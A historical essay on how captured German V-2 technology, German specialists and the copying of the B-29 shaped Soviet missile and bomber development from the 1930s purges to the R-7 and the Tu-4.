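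Tukhachevsky's support became dangerous in 1937, when Stalin had him shot. The secret police then arrested the institute's director and his deputy, and executed both in January 1938. The deputy had named Glushko under torture, and the police arrested Glushko in March and Korolev in June. A court sentenced Korolev to ten years, and in 1939 he was digging in a gold mine at Kolyma, in the far northeast, where he lost half his teeth to scurvy. Of the 600 prisoners in the camp when he arrived, 200 were still alive when he left about four months later. He then worked in prison design bureaus, mostly on aircraft, until the summer of 1944.

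By the end of the war the most powerful Soviet rocket engine in use had a thrust of one and a half tons, compared with 25 to 27 tons for the V-2's engine. Georgy Tyulin, an artillery officer who studied the German missiles, blamed the arrests for the difference. Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, agrees that the arrests held back work on rocket aircraft, but thinks that even without them Soviet designers would probably not have gone on to build a long-range missile.

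Harrison, an economic historian, has the better argument. Britain and the United States had no purges and did not build a V-2 either. By his account, the missile may have cost Germany 50 percent more than the atomic bomb cost the United States. The Red Army got far more use out of the Katyusha, a small solid-fuelled rocket that crews fired in salvos from trucks. The purges deprived the Soviet Union of experienced people and several years of work on engines, but it probably would not have built a V-2 even without them.

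### What the Americans left behind

Soviet engineers first handled parts of a V-2 in August 1944, after Churchill asked Stalin to let British experts inspect a German test range in Poland that the Red Army was about to capture. A small group in Moscow worked out the missile's layout from the wreckage. The aviation minister, Aleksei Shakhurin, asked leading aircraft designers whether such rockets had a military future. They said no, and he broke up the group in November.

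On 5 May 1945 the Red Army took Peenemünde, the base on the Baltic where the Germans had developed the V-2, and found it almost deserted. Wernher von Braun, its technical director, had gone over to the Americans with most of the leading engineers, a loss Stalin reportedly called "absolutely intolerable". American troops had reached the Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen in Thuringia where the SS had forced concentration camp prisoners to build the missiles. Before handing the area to the Red Army, they shipped out about 100 V-2s and 14 tons of technical papers.

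Harrison reports that Soviet teams found ten complete V-2s and sent five home. At Lehesten, where German engineers had tested the engines, another team found more than 50 already tested combustion chambers in an underground store and 15 undamaged railway cars of equipment.

The drawings were harder to find. Vasily Mishin, an engineer in his late twenties, went to Prague to follow a rumor about a missing trainload of them. There he found an office that had coordinated scores of wartime suppliers in four countries, and he brought back a large set of design documents. Other searchers found papers on the guidance system in Vienna.

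The most senior German the Soviets recruited was Helmut Gröttrup, who had been assistant to the head of the guidance laboratory at Peenemünde. He moved from the American zone to the Soviet zone in September 1945, largely because the Soviets offered him work in Germany and the Americans would have taken him out of the country.

### The institutes in Thuringia

In July 1945 Boris Chertok, a Soviet specialist in control systems, helped set up a joint institute called RABE in Bleicherode, a town near Nordhausen. He ran it with the German engineer Günther Rosenplänter, starting with about 200 German technicians. Korolev and Glushko arrived that September because Lev Gaydukov, the general who oversaw the work, had given Stalin a list of rocket engineers whom the police had imprisoned.

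Gaydukov also needed a ministry that wanted to develop missiles. Most of his engineers still belonged to the aviation ministry, and when its minister, Shakhurin, tried to recall them, Gaydukov ignored the order. He finally found a backer in Dmitry Ustinov, the armaments minister.

In March 1946 Gaydukov combined the scattered groups into the Institute Nordhausen, with himself as director and Korolev as chief engineer. Chertok, in *The Institute Nordhausen*, a chapter of his memoirs, describes its main parts:

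| Place | Work | In charge |
|---|---|---|
| Bleicherode (Institute RABE) | Control systems | Nikolai Pilyugin and Chertok, with German co-directors |
| Lehesten and the Montania factory | Engines | Glushko |
| Kleinbodungen | Assembling missiles | Yevgeny Kurilo |
| Sömmerda | Restoring the drawings | Vasily Budnik, then Mishin |
| A former savings bank in Bleicherode | Trajectories and aerodynamics | Tyulin |
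| Gröttrup's bureau | A history of the V-2 and ideas for improving it | Gröttrup |

Harrison counts 1,200 German rocket specialists working for the Soviets by the spring of 1946. Chertok gives a German estimate of 6,000 staff that summer, or more than 7,000 including employees of outside suppliers. The figures are compatible if the larger one includes ordinary workers. The Soviet side was much smaller, with 284 people in August 1945.

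Good food made recruiting easier. Every two weeks an engineer with a degree received 60 eggs, five pounds of butter and twelve pounds of meat, which hardly anyone else in Germany could get.

The assemblers began with parts from the ruins of the Mittelwerk. When something was missing, German employees crossed into the western zones and traded food, tobacco or alcohol for it. Some parts had to be made new, including the gyroscopes, the spinning instruments that sense which way the missile is pointing. Siemens had made the originals, but the institute ordered copies from Zeiss, the optics company in Jena, which delivered 20 sets in about six months. Two of the German specialists doubted that the copies would be as precise as the originals, and flight tests later showed that they were not.

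By October 1946 the institute had assembled twelve missiles and collected parts for about ten more. Testers laid each finished missile on its side and ran its systems together. Each had at least ten faults, typically missing electrical connections or short circuits, and smoke sometimes came out during the tests.

Chertok thought nobody could have organized work on this scale in the Soviet Union in the first two years after the war. He was defending his own project, but the Zeiss order supports his claim. A Soviet factory would have needed much longer to learn to make those gyroscopes, while the institute could pay a company with decades of experience in precision instruments.

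### The deportation of October 1946

The missile decree of 13 May 1946 had already ordered ministries to have housing ready for several hundred Germans by 15 October. Harrison suggests two likely reasons for moving them: the work was hard to keep secret so close to the western zones, and Soviet diplomats were calling for western Germany to disarm while their own government ran missile factories in the east.

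In early October, Ivan Serov, Beria's deputy, asked the Soviet managers to list the Germans they wanted. Those listed would be taken to the Soviet Union whether they agreed or not, though they could bring their families and furniture. Serov also told the managers to hold a banquet and get the Germans drunk.

The Russians held the party on the evening of 22 October. The Germans drank as much as they liked, while the Russians were under orders to stay sober. At four in the morning, army trucks drove into the town, and interpreters woke the families to tell them they were leaving for the Soviet Union. One scientist pretended to have poisoned himself. Gröttrup's wife would not go without her two cows, so the soldiers found a wagon for them and filled it with hay. Chertok remembers one volunteer, a woman from the archive who hoped to find her husband, a prisoner of war in Russia.

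Korolev reportedly disliked the operation and said that "we must have a little more self-respect". The Germans' papers referred to a five-year contract, but the last of the rocket specialists did not get home until 1953.

Published counts of the people deported range from about 150 to 6,000, mainly because they cover different groups:

| Count | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | Rocket specialists on Gaydukov's list | Siddiqi |
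| 495 | The same specialists and their families | Siddiqi |
| 2,800 | Rocket and aviation specialists | Harrison |
| 3,000 to 3,500 | Specialists in all fields | Harrison |
| About 6,000 | Germans from all technical industries, probably with some relatives | Siddiqi |

Rocket engineers were therefore only about one in twenty of the specialists on the trains. Harrison also repeats an estimate that 200,000 German scientific workers and their relatives were living in the Soviet Union by 1948. That figure is more than 30 times the highest count for October 1946, and believable only if it includes a great many people who were not scientists.

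The trains took most of the rocket specialists to NII-88, the new missile institute near Moscow. The institute later sent many of them to an island in Lake Seliger to work on their own designs.

### The launches of 1947

Korolev had seen a V-2 launch once before, in October 1945, when the Western Allies fired one from the German coast and invited a Soviet delegation. The American general in charge would not let him into the viewing area, so he watched from outside the compound.

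For its own launches, the Soviet government chose Kapustin Yar, a site in the steppe near the lower Volga with almost no buildings. The engineers lived and worked there in two special trains that German railway companies had built for them. Each train had laboratories, workshops, sleeping cars, showers and an armored car for controlling the launch. Chertok writes that in the first years the engineers could not imagine working at the site without the trains.

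In October and November 1947 the launch crews, with help from German specialists, fired eleven of the reassembled V-2s. Five reached the target, which Harrison considers about as good as the Germans had managed during the war. The crews had learned to prepare and fire the missile, but most of the hardware came from Germany, and they still did not know whether Soviet factories could make one.

### The R-1, a V-2 from Soviet factories

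In August 1946, Ustinov had visited Bleicherode and decided what those factories would do. Engineers at Bleicherode had already found many faults in the V-2 and wanted to design something better, but he told them to reproduce it first and prove that they could do as well as the Germans. He said that the country had every right to the technology because "we paid for it with a great deal of blood", and that anyone who disagreed could find another job.

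NII-88 started out in poor conditions. It occupied an old artillery factory where the roofs leaked and the heating did not work. Many employees lived in barracks or tents, and at least 1,832 people quit in 1946. Korolev's department had 60 engineers.

Materials were a larger problem. *Unique PHOTOS Detailing Creation of USSR's First Ballistic Missile Released* (2018), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says that engineers had to create a domestic supply of components and materials from scratch. An engineer can copy the shape of a part from a captured missile but may not be able to get the metal or rubber it is made of. If a Soviet mill cannot make the German steel for a tank wall, a weaker steel must be thicker, which makes the tank heavier and shortens the missile's range. Seals are even harder to replace, because liquid oxygen is colder than minus 180 degrees Celsius and ordinary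 rubber turns brittle at much warmer temperatures. Each substitute needs its own tests and may require changes to the parts around it.

Harrison, following the German historian Ulrich Albrecht, thinks "reverse engineering" is a misleading name for what Soviet industry did. Adapting a foreign design to local conditions usually took a lot of research, and attempts to copy without adapting mostly failed. Korolev's team changed the tail, the instrument compartment and parts of the guidance system, so the R-1 was not an exact copy of the V-2.

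The first R-1 launch, in September 1948, failed, and the first success came on 10 October. Zak writes in *R-1 rocket* that the factory delivered twelve missiles, of which nine flew and seven hit the target area. Harrison says that all twelve flew, with the same seven successes. Zak's version is more likely, since the number delivered is easy to mistake for the number launched.

The R-1 succeeded in seven of nine tests, compared with five of eleven for the V-2 the year before, but these numbers are small. If the two missiles had been equally reliable, luck alone would have given the R-1 a lead at least this large about one time in six. The army did not accept the R-1 for service until November 1950, two years after these tests.

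### What the engineers learned from copying

Those two years went largely into making the missile reliable. If a missile has 200 parts that must all work, and each works 99.5 percent of the time, the missile works only 37 percent of the time. If each part works 99.9 percent of the time, the figure rises to 82 percent. Even with a better design, an improvement like this requires factories to inspect every part, and testers to find the cause of each failure and make sure the supplier fixes it.

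The suppliers also belonged to different ministries. The aviation ministry made the engines, the shipbuilding ministry the gyroscopes, the communications ministry the guidance equipment, the chemical ministry the propellants, and the machine-building ministry the launch equipment. Officially, a designer who needed a change from another ministry had to send the request up through his own ministry and down through the other.

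Korolev got around this with an informal Council of Chief Designers, which he chaired from late 1947. Its six members were responsible for the main parts of the missile and had all worked together in Germany. They could agree on a change in one meeting. Chertok quotes Korolev as saying that the most valuable result of their time in Germany was "a solid creative team of like-minded individuals".

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, likewise argues that the R-1 was most useful as training. By the time its designers had perfected it, the missile was nearly useless as a weapon because of its short range and poor accuracy.

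Korolev had little enthusiasm for the R-1 and thought that merely copying the V-2 was a waste of time. By early 1946 Mishin and Budnik were already studying a version with twice the range. The V-2 had serious flaws, including a badly designed tail that made it unstable. Its warhead also stayed attached to the empty tanks and engine all the way to the target, which limited the range.

Korolev was right about the missile, but Ustinov was probably right about the factories. A better design would have needed many of the same materials, instruments and suppliers. It would also have been harder to debug, because the engineers, unlike the bomb designers at KB-11, would not have known that their design worked. Copying did not stop Korolev from working on his larger missile, though it took up people and factory space he could have used for it.

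### How much time the V-2 saved

Historians have been less willing to estimate how much time German technology saved the Soviet missile program than how much time espionage saved the atomic program. Harrison ranks the three kinds of German help but doesn't estimate the years saved. He puts the idea first, because the V-2 showed that a large long-range missile was possible. He puts the hardware and documents second, and the German specialists last, because the Soviet Union had capable rocket engineers of its own.

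In 1944, the minister Shakhurin would not fund a missile program, even with pieces of a V-2 in Moscow. His decision supports Harrison's first choice. It is hard to imagine Stalin ordering a missile program in May 1946 without the V-2.

Harrison's low ranking of the German specialists is fair for the 152 who went to Russia, because the Soviets made poor use of them, but less fair for the thousands who worked in Thuringia. Without their help, a few hundred Soviet engineers could not have restored the drawings, made the missing instruments and assembled a dozen missiles there.

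A comparison with the German program suggests that captured German technology saved the Soviet Union roughly three years. The German army set the V-2's requirements in 1936 and first flew it successfully in October 1942, about six years later. Its engineers started from roughly where the Soviet Union was in 1945, since their A-3 rocket of 1937 also had an engine of about one and a half tons of thrust. The Soviet Union took a little over three years, from the founding of Institute RABE in July 1945 to the first successful R-1 flight in October 1948.

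The true saving could easily have been one year or five. Harrison thinks the Germans could have tested the V-2 in 1940 if Hitler had not expected the war to end too soon for the missile to matter, which would cut the saving to less than a year. But Soviet industry in 1945 was poorer than German industry in 1936 and had just been through a devastating war, so Soviet engineers working alone would probably have taken longer than the Germans did.

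## From the V-2 copy to the R-7 intercontinental missile

Korolev's engineers extended the range of their missiles from the R-1's 300 kilometers to an intercontinental 8,000 or so in three steps. The R-2 and the R-5 were enlarged and improved V-2s. The R-7 was a new kind of missile, and historians have argued ever since about how much of it was German.

| Missile | Range | Thrust at launch | First flight | Main changes |
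|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | About 300 km | 27 tons | September 1948 | V-2 in Soviet materials |
| R-2 | 600 km | 35 tons | October 1950 (test version in September 1949) | Separating warhead; alcohol tank forms part of the body |
| R-5 | 1,200 km | 44 tons | March 1953 | Both tanks form part of the body |
| R-7 | About 8,000 km | About 400 tons | May 1957 | Two stages; kerosene fuel; 20 main combustion chambers |

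The V-2 carried its propellants in tanks inside a separate outer shell. The R-2 saved weight by using the wall of its alcohol tank as the outer wall of the missile. Korolev had wanted to do the same with the oxygen tank but gave up the idea during 1947, according to *German A-4 team in Moscow*, a page on space writer Anatoly Zak's site RussianSpaceWeb. The R-2 also released its warhead after the engine stopped, so the body no longer had to survive the fall through the atmosphere.

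Korolev pressed for the larger R-2 throughout 1947, but Stalin wanted the copy of the V-2 first. A decree of April 1948 allowed only experimental work on the R-2. In its first full series of tests, in late 1950, all twelve missiles failed to meet the main aims, and the R-2 did not enter service until 1951.

For the R-5, Glushko raised the thrust of the V-2's engine by more than half while still using alcohol as fuel. In November 1953 Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, proposed in a letter that the missile carry a nuclear bomb. Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program* identifies this letter as the first of the key archive documents to mention a nuclear warhead on a rocket. The R-5 could hit targets in Europe, the Middle East and Japan, but not in the United States.

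### Why a larger V-2 could not cross an ocean

On short flights, a missile's range is roughly proportional to the square of its speed when the engine stops, so the R-5 needed only about twice the speed of the R-1 to fly four times as far. The R-1 reached about 1.5 kilometers per second, while a flight of 8,000 kilometers requires about 7 kilometers per second.

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the formula for this speed in 1903:

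speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

The exhaust speed is how fast the gas leaves the engine. The natural logarithm, ln, grows slowly, so doubling the mass ratio adds only about 0.7 times the exhaust speed to the rocket's final speed.

A V-2 weighed about 13 tons with full tanks and 4 tons empty, a ratio of about 3.2. Its exhaust left at about 2 kilometers per second. Since ln 3.2 is about 1.16, the rocket equation gives a top speed of 2.3 kilometers per second, but gravity and air resistance reduced that by about a third.

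The formula does not include the missile's size. If engineers had made every part of a V-2 ten times heavier, the ratio would still have been 3.2, and the missile would have carried a much larger warhead about the same distance. Reaching 7 kilometers per second with the same exhaust speed would require a ratio of 33. Propellant would then make up 97 percent of the missile's weight, slightly more than the share of drink in a full soft-drink can (about 96 percent), leaving 3 percent for the structure, engine and warhead.

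Engineers get around this by building the missile in stages and dropping each one when it is empty. Three stages with the V-2's ratio and exhaust speed would gain 7 kilometers per second. But a V-2 weighed about 13 times as much as its warhead, and each stage has to carry everything above it, so a three-stage missile built this way would weigh 13 × 13 × 13, or about 2,200 tons for each ton of warhead.

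Better engines burning kerosene could raise the exhaust speed to about 3 kilometers per second in thin air. Two stages would then be enough, and the weight would fall to 13 × 13, or 169 tons per ton of warhead. The R-7 weighed about 280 tons and carried a warhead of more than five tons, so it needed only roughly 50 tons per ton of warhead. Most of this further reduction came from a lighter structure. These figures leave out gravity and air resistance, which made the designers' task somewhat harder.

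### The designs from Gorodomlya island

In June 1947 Gröttrup's German group began work on the G-1, a competitor to Korolev's R-2 with the same 600-kilometer range. Both of its tanks formed part of the missile's body, and its warhead separated from the rest of the missile. A radio beam from the ground largely guided it, which saved weight on board.

NII-88 reviewed the design on 25 September 1947. Gröttrup used twelve large drawings to explain it to about sixty Russian scientists, officers and officials. The two reviewers were Mishin and Mikhail Tikhonravov, an old colleague of Korolev's who now worked at a military institute. Both were generally favorable, but Mishin had helped design the R-2 and argued that Soviet factories could build it sooner. NII-88 approved the G-1 in principle and asked for a more detailed design. The Germans would receive the same answer later.

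Mishin had an obvious interest in the outcome, but he was probably right about the factories, which had not yet made a working V-2. The competition also slowed Korolev down. Ustinov's ministry liked the German project and ordered some Soviet departments at NII-88 to help with its calculations, which took people away from the R-2.

The ministry paid the Germans well. RussianSpaceWeb gives Gröttrup's salary as 8,500 rubles a month, compared with 6,000 for Korolev. Gröttrup still went on strike in April 1947, partly because nobody would tell him what the rest of NII-88 was doing. He went back to work that summer, apparently without punishment.

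By late 1948 his group had raised the G-1's planned range to 810 kilometers. Gröttrup told a visiting delegation that further development made no sense unless his people could carry out experiments, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, an article by Zak. NII-88 praised the work and did not build the missile. The group then designed a series of others:

| German design | Years | Planned range | Main idea |
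|---|---|---|---|
| G-1 | 1947–49 | 600 km, later 810 km | Lighter V-2 with beam guidance |
| G-2 | 1948–49 | 2,500 km | Three engines, two of which drop off in flight |
| G-1M | 1949 | 1,100 km | G-1 body with an improved V-2 engine |
| G-4 | 1949–50 | 3,000 km | Cone without fins, with a single 100-ton engine |
| G-5 | 1949–50 | Similar to the G-4 | Winged missile launched by a G-1 |
| G-3 | 1949–50 | 8,000–10,000 km | Diagrams and basic calculations only |

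Of the German designs, the G-4 came closest to influencing the Soviet missile program. In April 1949 Ustinov visited the island and asked the Germans to design a missile that could carry three tons over 3,000 kilometers. Korolev was already designing the R-3 to the same requirements, so Ustinov was probably looking for ideas or for a check on Korolev's work. The Germans had only three months to produce their first plan. On 1 October Korolev and two managers from NII-88 came to hear the results and took the papers away, and the Germans learned almost nothing about what happened next.

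None of the German proposals went beyond preliminary design, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The German group could calculate trajectories and test small components, but building a missile required hundreds of suppliers, and only Korolev had access to them.

### Why the Germans worked alone

By January 1949, all but two of the 172 Germans working for the armaments ministry were on Gorodomlya. In *Gorodomlya Island*, Albring, the group's aerodynamics expert, describes a village surrounded by barbed wire and armed guards, where the inhabitants wore white to play tennis. The Germans could visit the nearest town only with an escort, and their letters gave a post office box as the return address.

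Korolev may have been partly responsible for the Germans' isolation. Chertok, who worked with him for decades, told Zak that Korolev had opposed German participation from the beginning and saw the Germans as possible competitors. Glushko was no more welcoming. He took his German engineers off work on an advanced version of the V-2 engine and gave some of them jobs such as designing factory foundations.

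But the government had planned to isolate the German engineers before they arrived. RussianSpaceWeb reports that on 31 August 1946, seven weeks before the deportation, Ustinov's ministry created the island branch to employ them while keeping them away from the rest of the rocket program. That May, an artillery officer had complained to Serov that Germans in Thuringia could see Soviet plans for later missiles. The rivalry over the G-1 therefore made an existing policy stricter.

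The policy was wasteful, but it was meant to keep the Germans from taking Soviet secrets with them when they were eventually sent home. The government ended their work on long-range missiles in the spring of 1950 and stopped showing them classified papers. At the end of that year Gröttrup resigned as head of the group. His successor, the guidance expert Johannes Hoch, soon moved to Moscow with five colleagues to work on anti-aircraft missiles, and died not long afterward.

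The Germans who worked for Glushko left in 1950. Those on the island went home in three groups, in December 1951, June 1952 and November 1953, except for a few who stayed on in Moscow to do other work. Gröttrup was in the last group, and in 1954 he wrote a report for the CIA. He could describe the G-1 and G-4 but had never had access to Korolev's designs.

Soviet rocketry began to grow independently several years before these departures, although the abstract of *German influence in USSR* dates that growth from the departures. No Germans attended the R-1 launches in 1948, and Soviet engineers designed and flew the R-2 without them.

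### From the R-3 to the order for the R-7

Korolev finished his plan for the R-3 in June 1949. Its single engine was to burn kerosene and produce 120 tons of thrust, more than four times as much as the V-2's. In the plan's introduction, he called the missile's range of 3,000 kilometers only a first step toward about 8,000. The engine proved too difficult, and the government abandoned the R-3 in the early 1950s. Korolev used its lighter structure in the R-5 and its fuel in the R-7.

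Stalin signed the decree for an intercontinental missile on 13 February 1953, three weeks before he died. According to Siddiqi, it covered both a ballistic missile and a winged cruise missile. Late that year the designers had to start again because the government wanted the missile to carry a hydrogen bomb, a much heavier payload. The government ordered the R-7 on 20 May 1954, six months after Gröttrup went home. The Germans therefore cannot have helped to develop the final design, though their earlier work may have influenced it.

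### Where the main features came from

The R-7 had a central stage with four boosters around it, and all five started on the ground. The boosters fell away after about two minutes, while the central stage kept burning. In a December 1947 report, Tikhonravov's group at the military institute NII-4 had compared this arrangement with stages stacked on top of each other. In a stack, the upper engine has to start in near-vacuum, which nobody in the Soviet Union knew how to do reliably. A stack would also be very long and hard to manufacture.

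Tikhonravov presented these ideas to the Academy of Artillery Sciences in July 1948. Most of the audience disliked them, and one senior officer suggested that the institute had taken up fantasy because it had too little to do. Korolev was one of the few who took them seriously. The following year, in his R-3 plan, he recommended parallel stages for an intercontinental missile.

The R-7's parallel stages were almost certainly a Soviet idea. The intercontinental missile that German engineers planned during the war had one stage on top of the other. The G-2, which dropped two of its three engines, was closer to the R-7, but the Germans designed it in 1948 and 1949, after Tikhonravov's report. Tikhonravov had reviewed the G-1 in the same month that he set up his group, but the G-1 had only one stage.

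German influence is hardest to assess in the R-7's engines. Each of the missile's five parts had one main engine with four combustion chambers, fed by a single set of pumps. Glushko had first tried to build large chambers, including an enlarged version of the V-2's for the R-3, but the flame inside them became unstable. After the Germans who had worked for him left, Glushko himself decided to group four small chambers, which were easier to control than one large one.

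The design of the chambers may owe more to the Germans. German authors credit Glushko's German engineers with contributing to two experimental engines, the KS-50 and ED-140, which helped him move beyond the V-2's chamber. RussianSpaceWeb objects that these authors relied on a single Russian publication, which does not credit the Germans. It adds that Glushko's team developed and tested the KS-50 in 1949, after the Germans had lost their active role around mid-1948.

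The first objection is strong, because the Russian publication does not support the claim. The dates are less conclusive, because an engine that ran in 1949 may have depended on drawings and experiments from a year or two earlier, when the Germans were still taking part. They could have contributed to these chambers, but how much is unknown. The fuel is evidence against German influence, since the R-7 burned kerosene and the Germans kept alcohol even in the G-4.

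The Germans also had part of the idea for the R-7's steering first. The V-2 steered with graphite vanes in its exhaust, which reduced the thrust. The R-7 used twelve small swiveling engines instead. The German G-2 and G-4 designs had already dropped the vanes while Korolev's missiles still used them, but the Germans planned to steer the G-2 by varying the thrust of its main engines. Korolev's own bureau developed the R-7's small steering engines after Glushko declined to. The Germans may therefore have encouraged the move away from vanes without supplying the replacement.

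Korolev's engineers and the Germans had both adopted a separating warhead by 1947. Korolev's engineers had begun studying the R-2 in Germany, where they worked with hundreds of Germans. V-2s often broke up during descent, so engineers in either group could easily have thought of separating the warhead from the rest of the missile. The idea is best described as a joint response to this problem with the V-2.

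Guidance is the part of the R-7 that drew most clearly on German work. The missile used gyroscopes and other onboard instruments, and its course was corrected by radio from the ground. German engineers had used both methods with the V-2 during the war, and Soviet engineers reproduced and improved the German radio and measuring equipment. Pilyugin also built an electronic device to simulate the R-2's steering, based directly on work by Hoch, who did not know that the R-2 was flying. This is good evidence that some German ideas reached the Soviet program from the island after 1947. The R-7 still needed far more accurate equipment than the V-2 had, and Soviet institutes developed that equipment.

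The R-7's shape is weak evidence that it was copied from German designs. Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, points out that it resembles the cones the Germans proposed, particularly in its four tapering boosters. Korolev could have taken the idea from the G-4, since he went to the island to hear about it. But the Germans chose a cone to keep a single missile stable without fins. The R-7's boosters had small fins, and they tapered so that they could lean against the central stage and push on it near the top.

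### The launches of 1957

In February 1955 the government approved a new test range near Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, later known as Baikonur. On 10 April 1957 Korolev and Vasily Ryabikov, who managed the industrial side of the program, told Khrushchev that the first launch was imminent.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 May 1957 | Control lost after a fire in one booster |
| 12 July 1957 | Missile spun and broke up after about half a minute |
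| 21 August 1957 | Full flight to Kamchatka; warhead broke up in the atmosphere |
| 7 September 1957 | Same result |
| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik in orbit |
| 3 November 1957 | Second satellite in orbit, with a dog on board |

According to the official report that Siddiqi describes, the missile in the first launch flew normally for 70 seconds and then left its planned path. In June the crew tried three times to launch a second missile, but it never left the ground. An electrical fault in the control system caused the July failure.

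The flight of 21 August proved that the R-7 could cover an intercontinental distance, but the warhead broke up on the way down, so the missile was not yet a usable weapon. The Soviet news agency announced the missile on 26 August without mentioning the breakup. Smithsonian magazine wrongly dates the announcement, in *Pravda*, to the day of the flight.

While engineers redesigned the nose cone, Korolev used the next rockets to launch satellites. He could put heavy ones into orbit because he had built the R-7 for such a heavy warhead.

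### How much of the R-7 was German

After news of the R-7 broke, an official at NATO's European headquarters reportedly exclaimed, "We captured the wrong Germans." The joke was based on the assumption that the Germans on Gorodomlya had built the missile, and many Western newspapers assumed the same about Sputnik.

Chertok wrote that the R-7 was free of German "birth marks". In his history of the Soviet space program, Siddiqi treats German help as essential in restoring the V-2 but marginal after 1947, because the Soviet engineers never built any of the Gorodomlya missiles. Willy Ley, a German-born rocket writer and a colleague of von Braun's, went further in 1968, saying that the Germans did not even introduce innovations. That is an overstatement, since they proposed many, and it is hard to reconcile with Pilyugin's use of Hoch's work.

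The German historian Matthias Uhl, by contrast, sees the transfer of German technology as the foundation of the Soviet missile industry and gives the Gorodomlya designs more weight than Siddiqi does. Przybilski (2002), in *The Germans and the Development of Rocket Engines in the USSR*, traces even today's Soyuz engines, which descend from the R-7's, to basic work by German experts. He cites the archives of Moscow enterprises and interviews with the Germans. Zak takes a middle position in Smithsonian magazine, writing that the Germans did not design Sputnik or its rocket but that their ideas influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work.

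Albring was convinced that the rocket that launched Sputnik was a genuine Soviet development, though he might have been expected to claim more for his own group. He said only that the Germans had "supported and helped". He finished his memoir in East Germany, where the press denied that Germans had played any part, but he could have changed it before he published it in 1991. In her foreword to the memoir, his English editor goes further than he did and writes that the Germans took part in designing and developing the missile that put Sputnik into orbit.

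The order in which the designs appeared is better evidence than either side's recollections, which cannot settle the question. The Germans handed over their designs and heard little back, so they could not know which ideas Korolev's engineers had used. The Soviet designers did know, but they had reasons to play down foreign help, and some had spent years competing with the Germans for money and approval. Judging by the order of the designs, Siddiqi is right about the missile as a whole, while Przybilski may be partly right about the engines.

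The American program also suggests that having the best German engineers was not decisive. The United States had von Braun, but its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, first flew its full range in November 1958, fifteen months after the R-7. A company designed the Atlas without him, using engines that grew out of American work on the V-2 engine. Losing the best German engineers to the Americans may therefore have hurt the Soviet Union less than it expected in 1945. But the comparison is little evidence of how much German technology mattered, because both countries had it.

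The R-7 would probably have flown within a few months of the same date without the work done on Gorodomlya. German work on combustion chambers could have saved the most time, because engines were the main obstacle to the R-3 and one of the main risks in the R-7. If the Germans in Glushko's bureau solved a problem that would have delayed him by a year, they may have saved much of that year.

The earlier German help contributed far more to the R-7. Korolev's council of designers had formed in Germany. The program also took its first engine, much of its early guidance equipment and the design of its first test stands from the V-2. By the time the government ordered the R-7, Soviet factories had spent six years making ballistic missiles and learning why they failed.

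By the estimate above, captured technology brought the R-1 forward by roughly three years, but it probably saved less time on the R-7. The final design had to wait until late 1953 for a decision on the warhead, and the designers had lost several years to the R-3. If the R-1 had not flown until 1951, Korolev might have skipped the R-3 and made up some of the lost time, though his engineers and suppliers would have had less practice when the order for the R-7 came. A reasonable guess is that captured technology saved the R-7 one to two years. Without that technology, the first Soviet intercontinental flight would then have come in 1958 or 1959, about when the American one did.

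## Copying without the makers: the Tu-4 bomber and research on unwritten skill

Soviet engineers rebuilt the V-2 with the help of Germans who had worked on it. In the same years, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev copied a more complicated machine, the American B-29 bomber, without help from any of the people who had made it.

The B-29 dropped the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Developing and building it cost about $3 billion, more than the American atomic bomb project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The crew sat in pressurized compartments, which ruled out large openings for guns, so gunners fired by remote control and analog computers helped them aim.

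### Three bombers and a wreck

On 29 July 1944 a B-29 called *Ramp Tramp*, damaged in a raid on Manchuria, landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed there later and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It then secretly let them escape through Iran but kept the aircraft. The Soviet government had earlier asked for 120 B-29s under Lend-Lease, and the US government had ignored the request.

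Tupolev was already designing a similar bomber, the "64", meant to carry four tons of bombs and have a range of 6,500 kilometers, according to FAS. It was behind schedule, and nobody had suitable bombing or navigation equipment for it. In June 1945 Stalin told him to drop it and copy the B-29. He had one year to finish the drawings and another to produce twenty aircraft for official trials.

Tupolev's bureau took one B-29 apart, kept another on the ground for reference, and used the third for flight tests and training. CBS News, reporting on research by the historian Von Hardesty, says the engineers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings. Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023) gives 105,000 as the number of drawings, probably a mix-up with the number of parts.

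Stalin insisted on an exact copy. This was sensible, because a change in one part can force changes in the parts around it, and Tupolev's engineers did not know why Boeing had made each part as it had. The rule also helped Tupolev refuse suppliers who wanted to use their own products, since he could point to the American sample. He was also strict because he feared that Beria would take even a harmless change for treason. The police had arrested him in 1937 on a false charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany.

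### Inches and millimeters

An exact copy of the B-29 was impossible because Soviet mills rolled aluminum in metric thicknesses. Mike's Research gives the bomber's skin as a sixteenth of an inch thick, which is 1.5875 millimeters. If a mill offered sheets of 1.5 and 1.8 millimeters, the thinner one would be 5.5 percent too thin and the thicker one would add 13 percent to the weight of the skin. Rounding up everywhere would have made the copy too heavy, and rounding down everywhere would have made it too weak.

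The engineers therefore worked out how strong each part had to be and chose among sheets from 0.8 to 1.8 millimeters thick. Officials also lowered the required safety margins to avoid further redesign. The finished prototype weighed only about 340 kilograms more than a B-29, or less than one percent. Although the orders were to change nothing, making the copy required engineers who could have designed an aircraft themselves.

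About 900 factories and research institutes took part in the Tu-4 project. Chemists had to identify plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants that Soviet industry had never made, and the remote-controlled guns needed switches and other parts that were equally new. Workers at the assembly plant in Kazan put in 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

The engine was an exception. Soviet factories had for years built engines under license from the American company Wright, and the designer Arkady Shvetsov had developed a large engine of his own from these. Tupolev used Shvetsov's engine instead of copying the B-29's Wright engine, and the bomber also had Soviet cannon. Soviet industry already made good engines and cannon, so copying the American ones would have taken time without improving the bomber.

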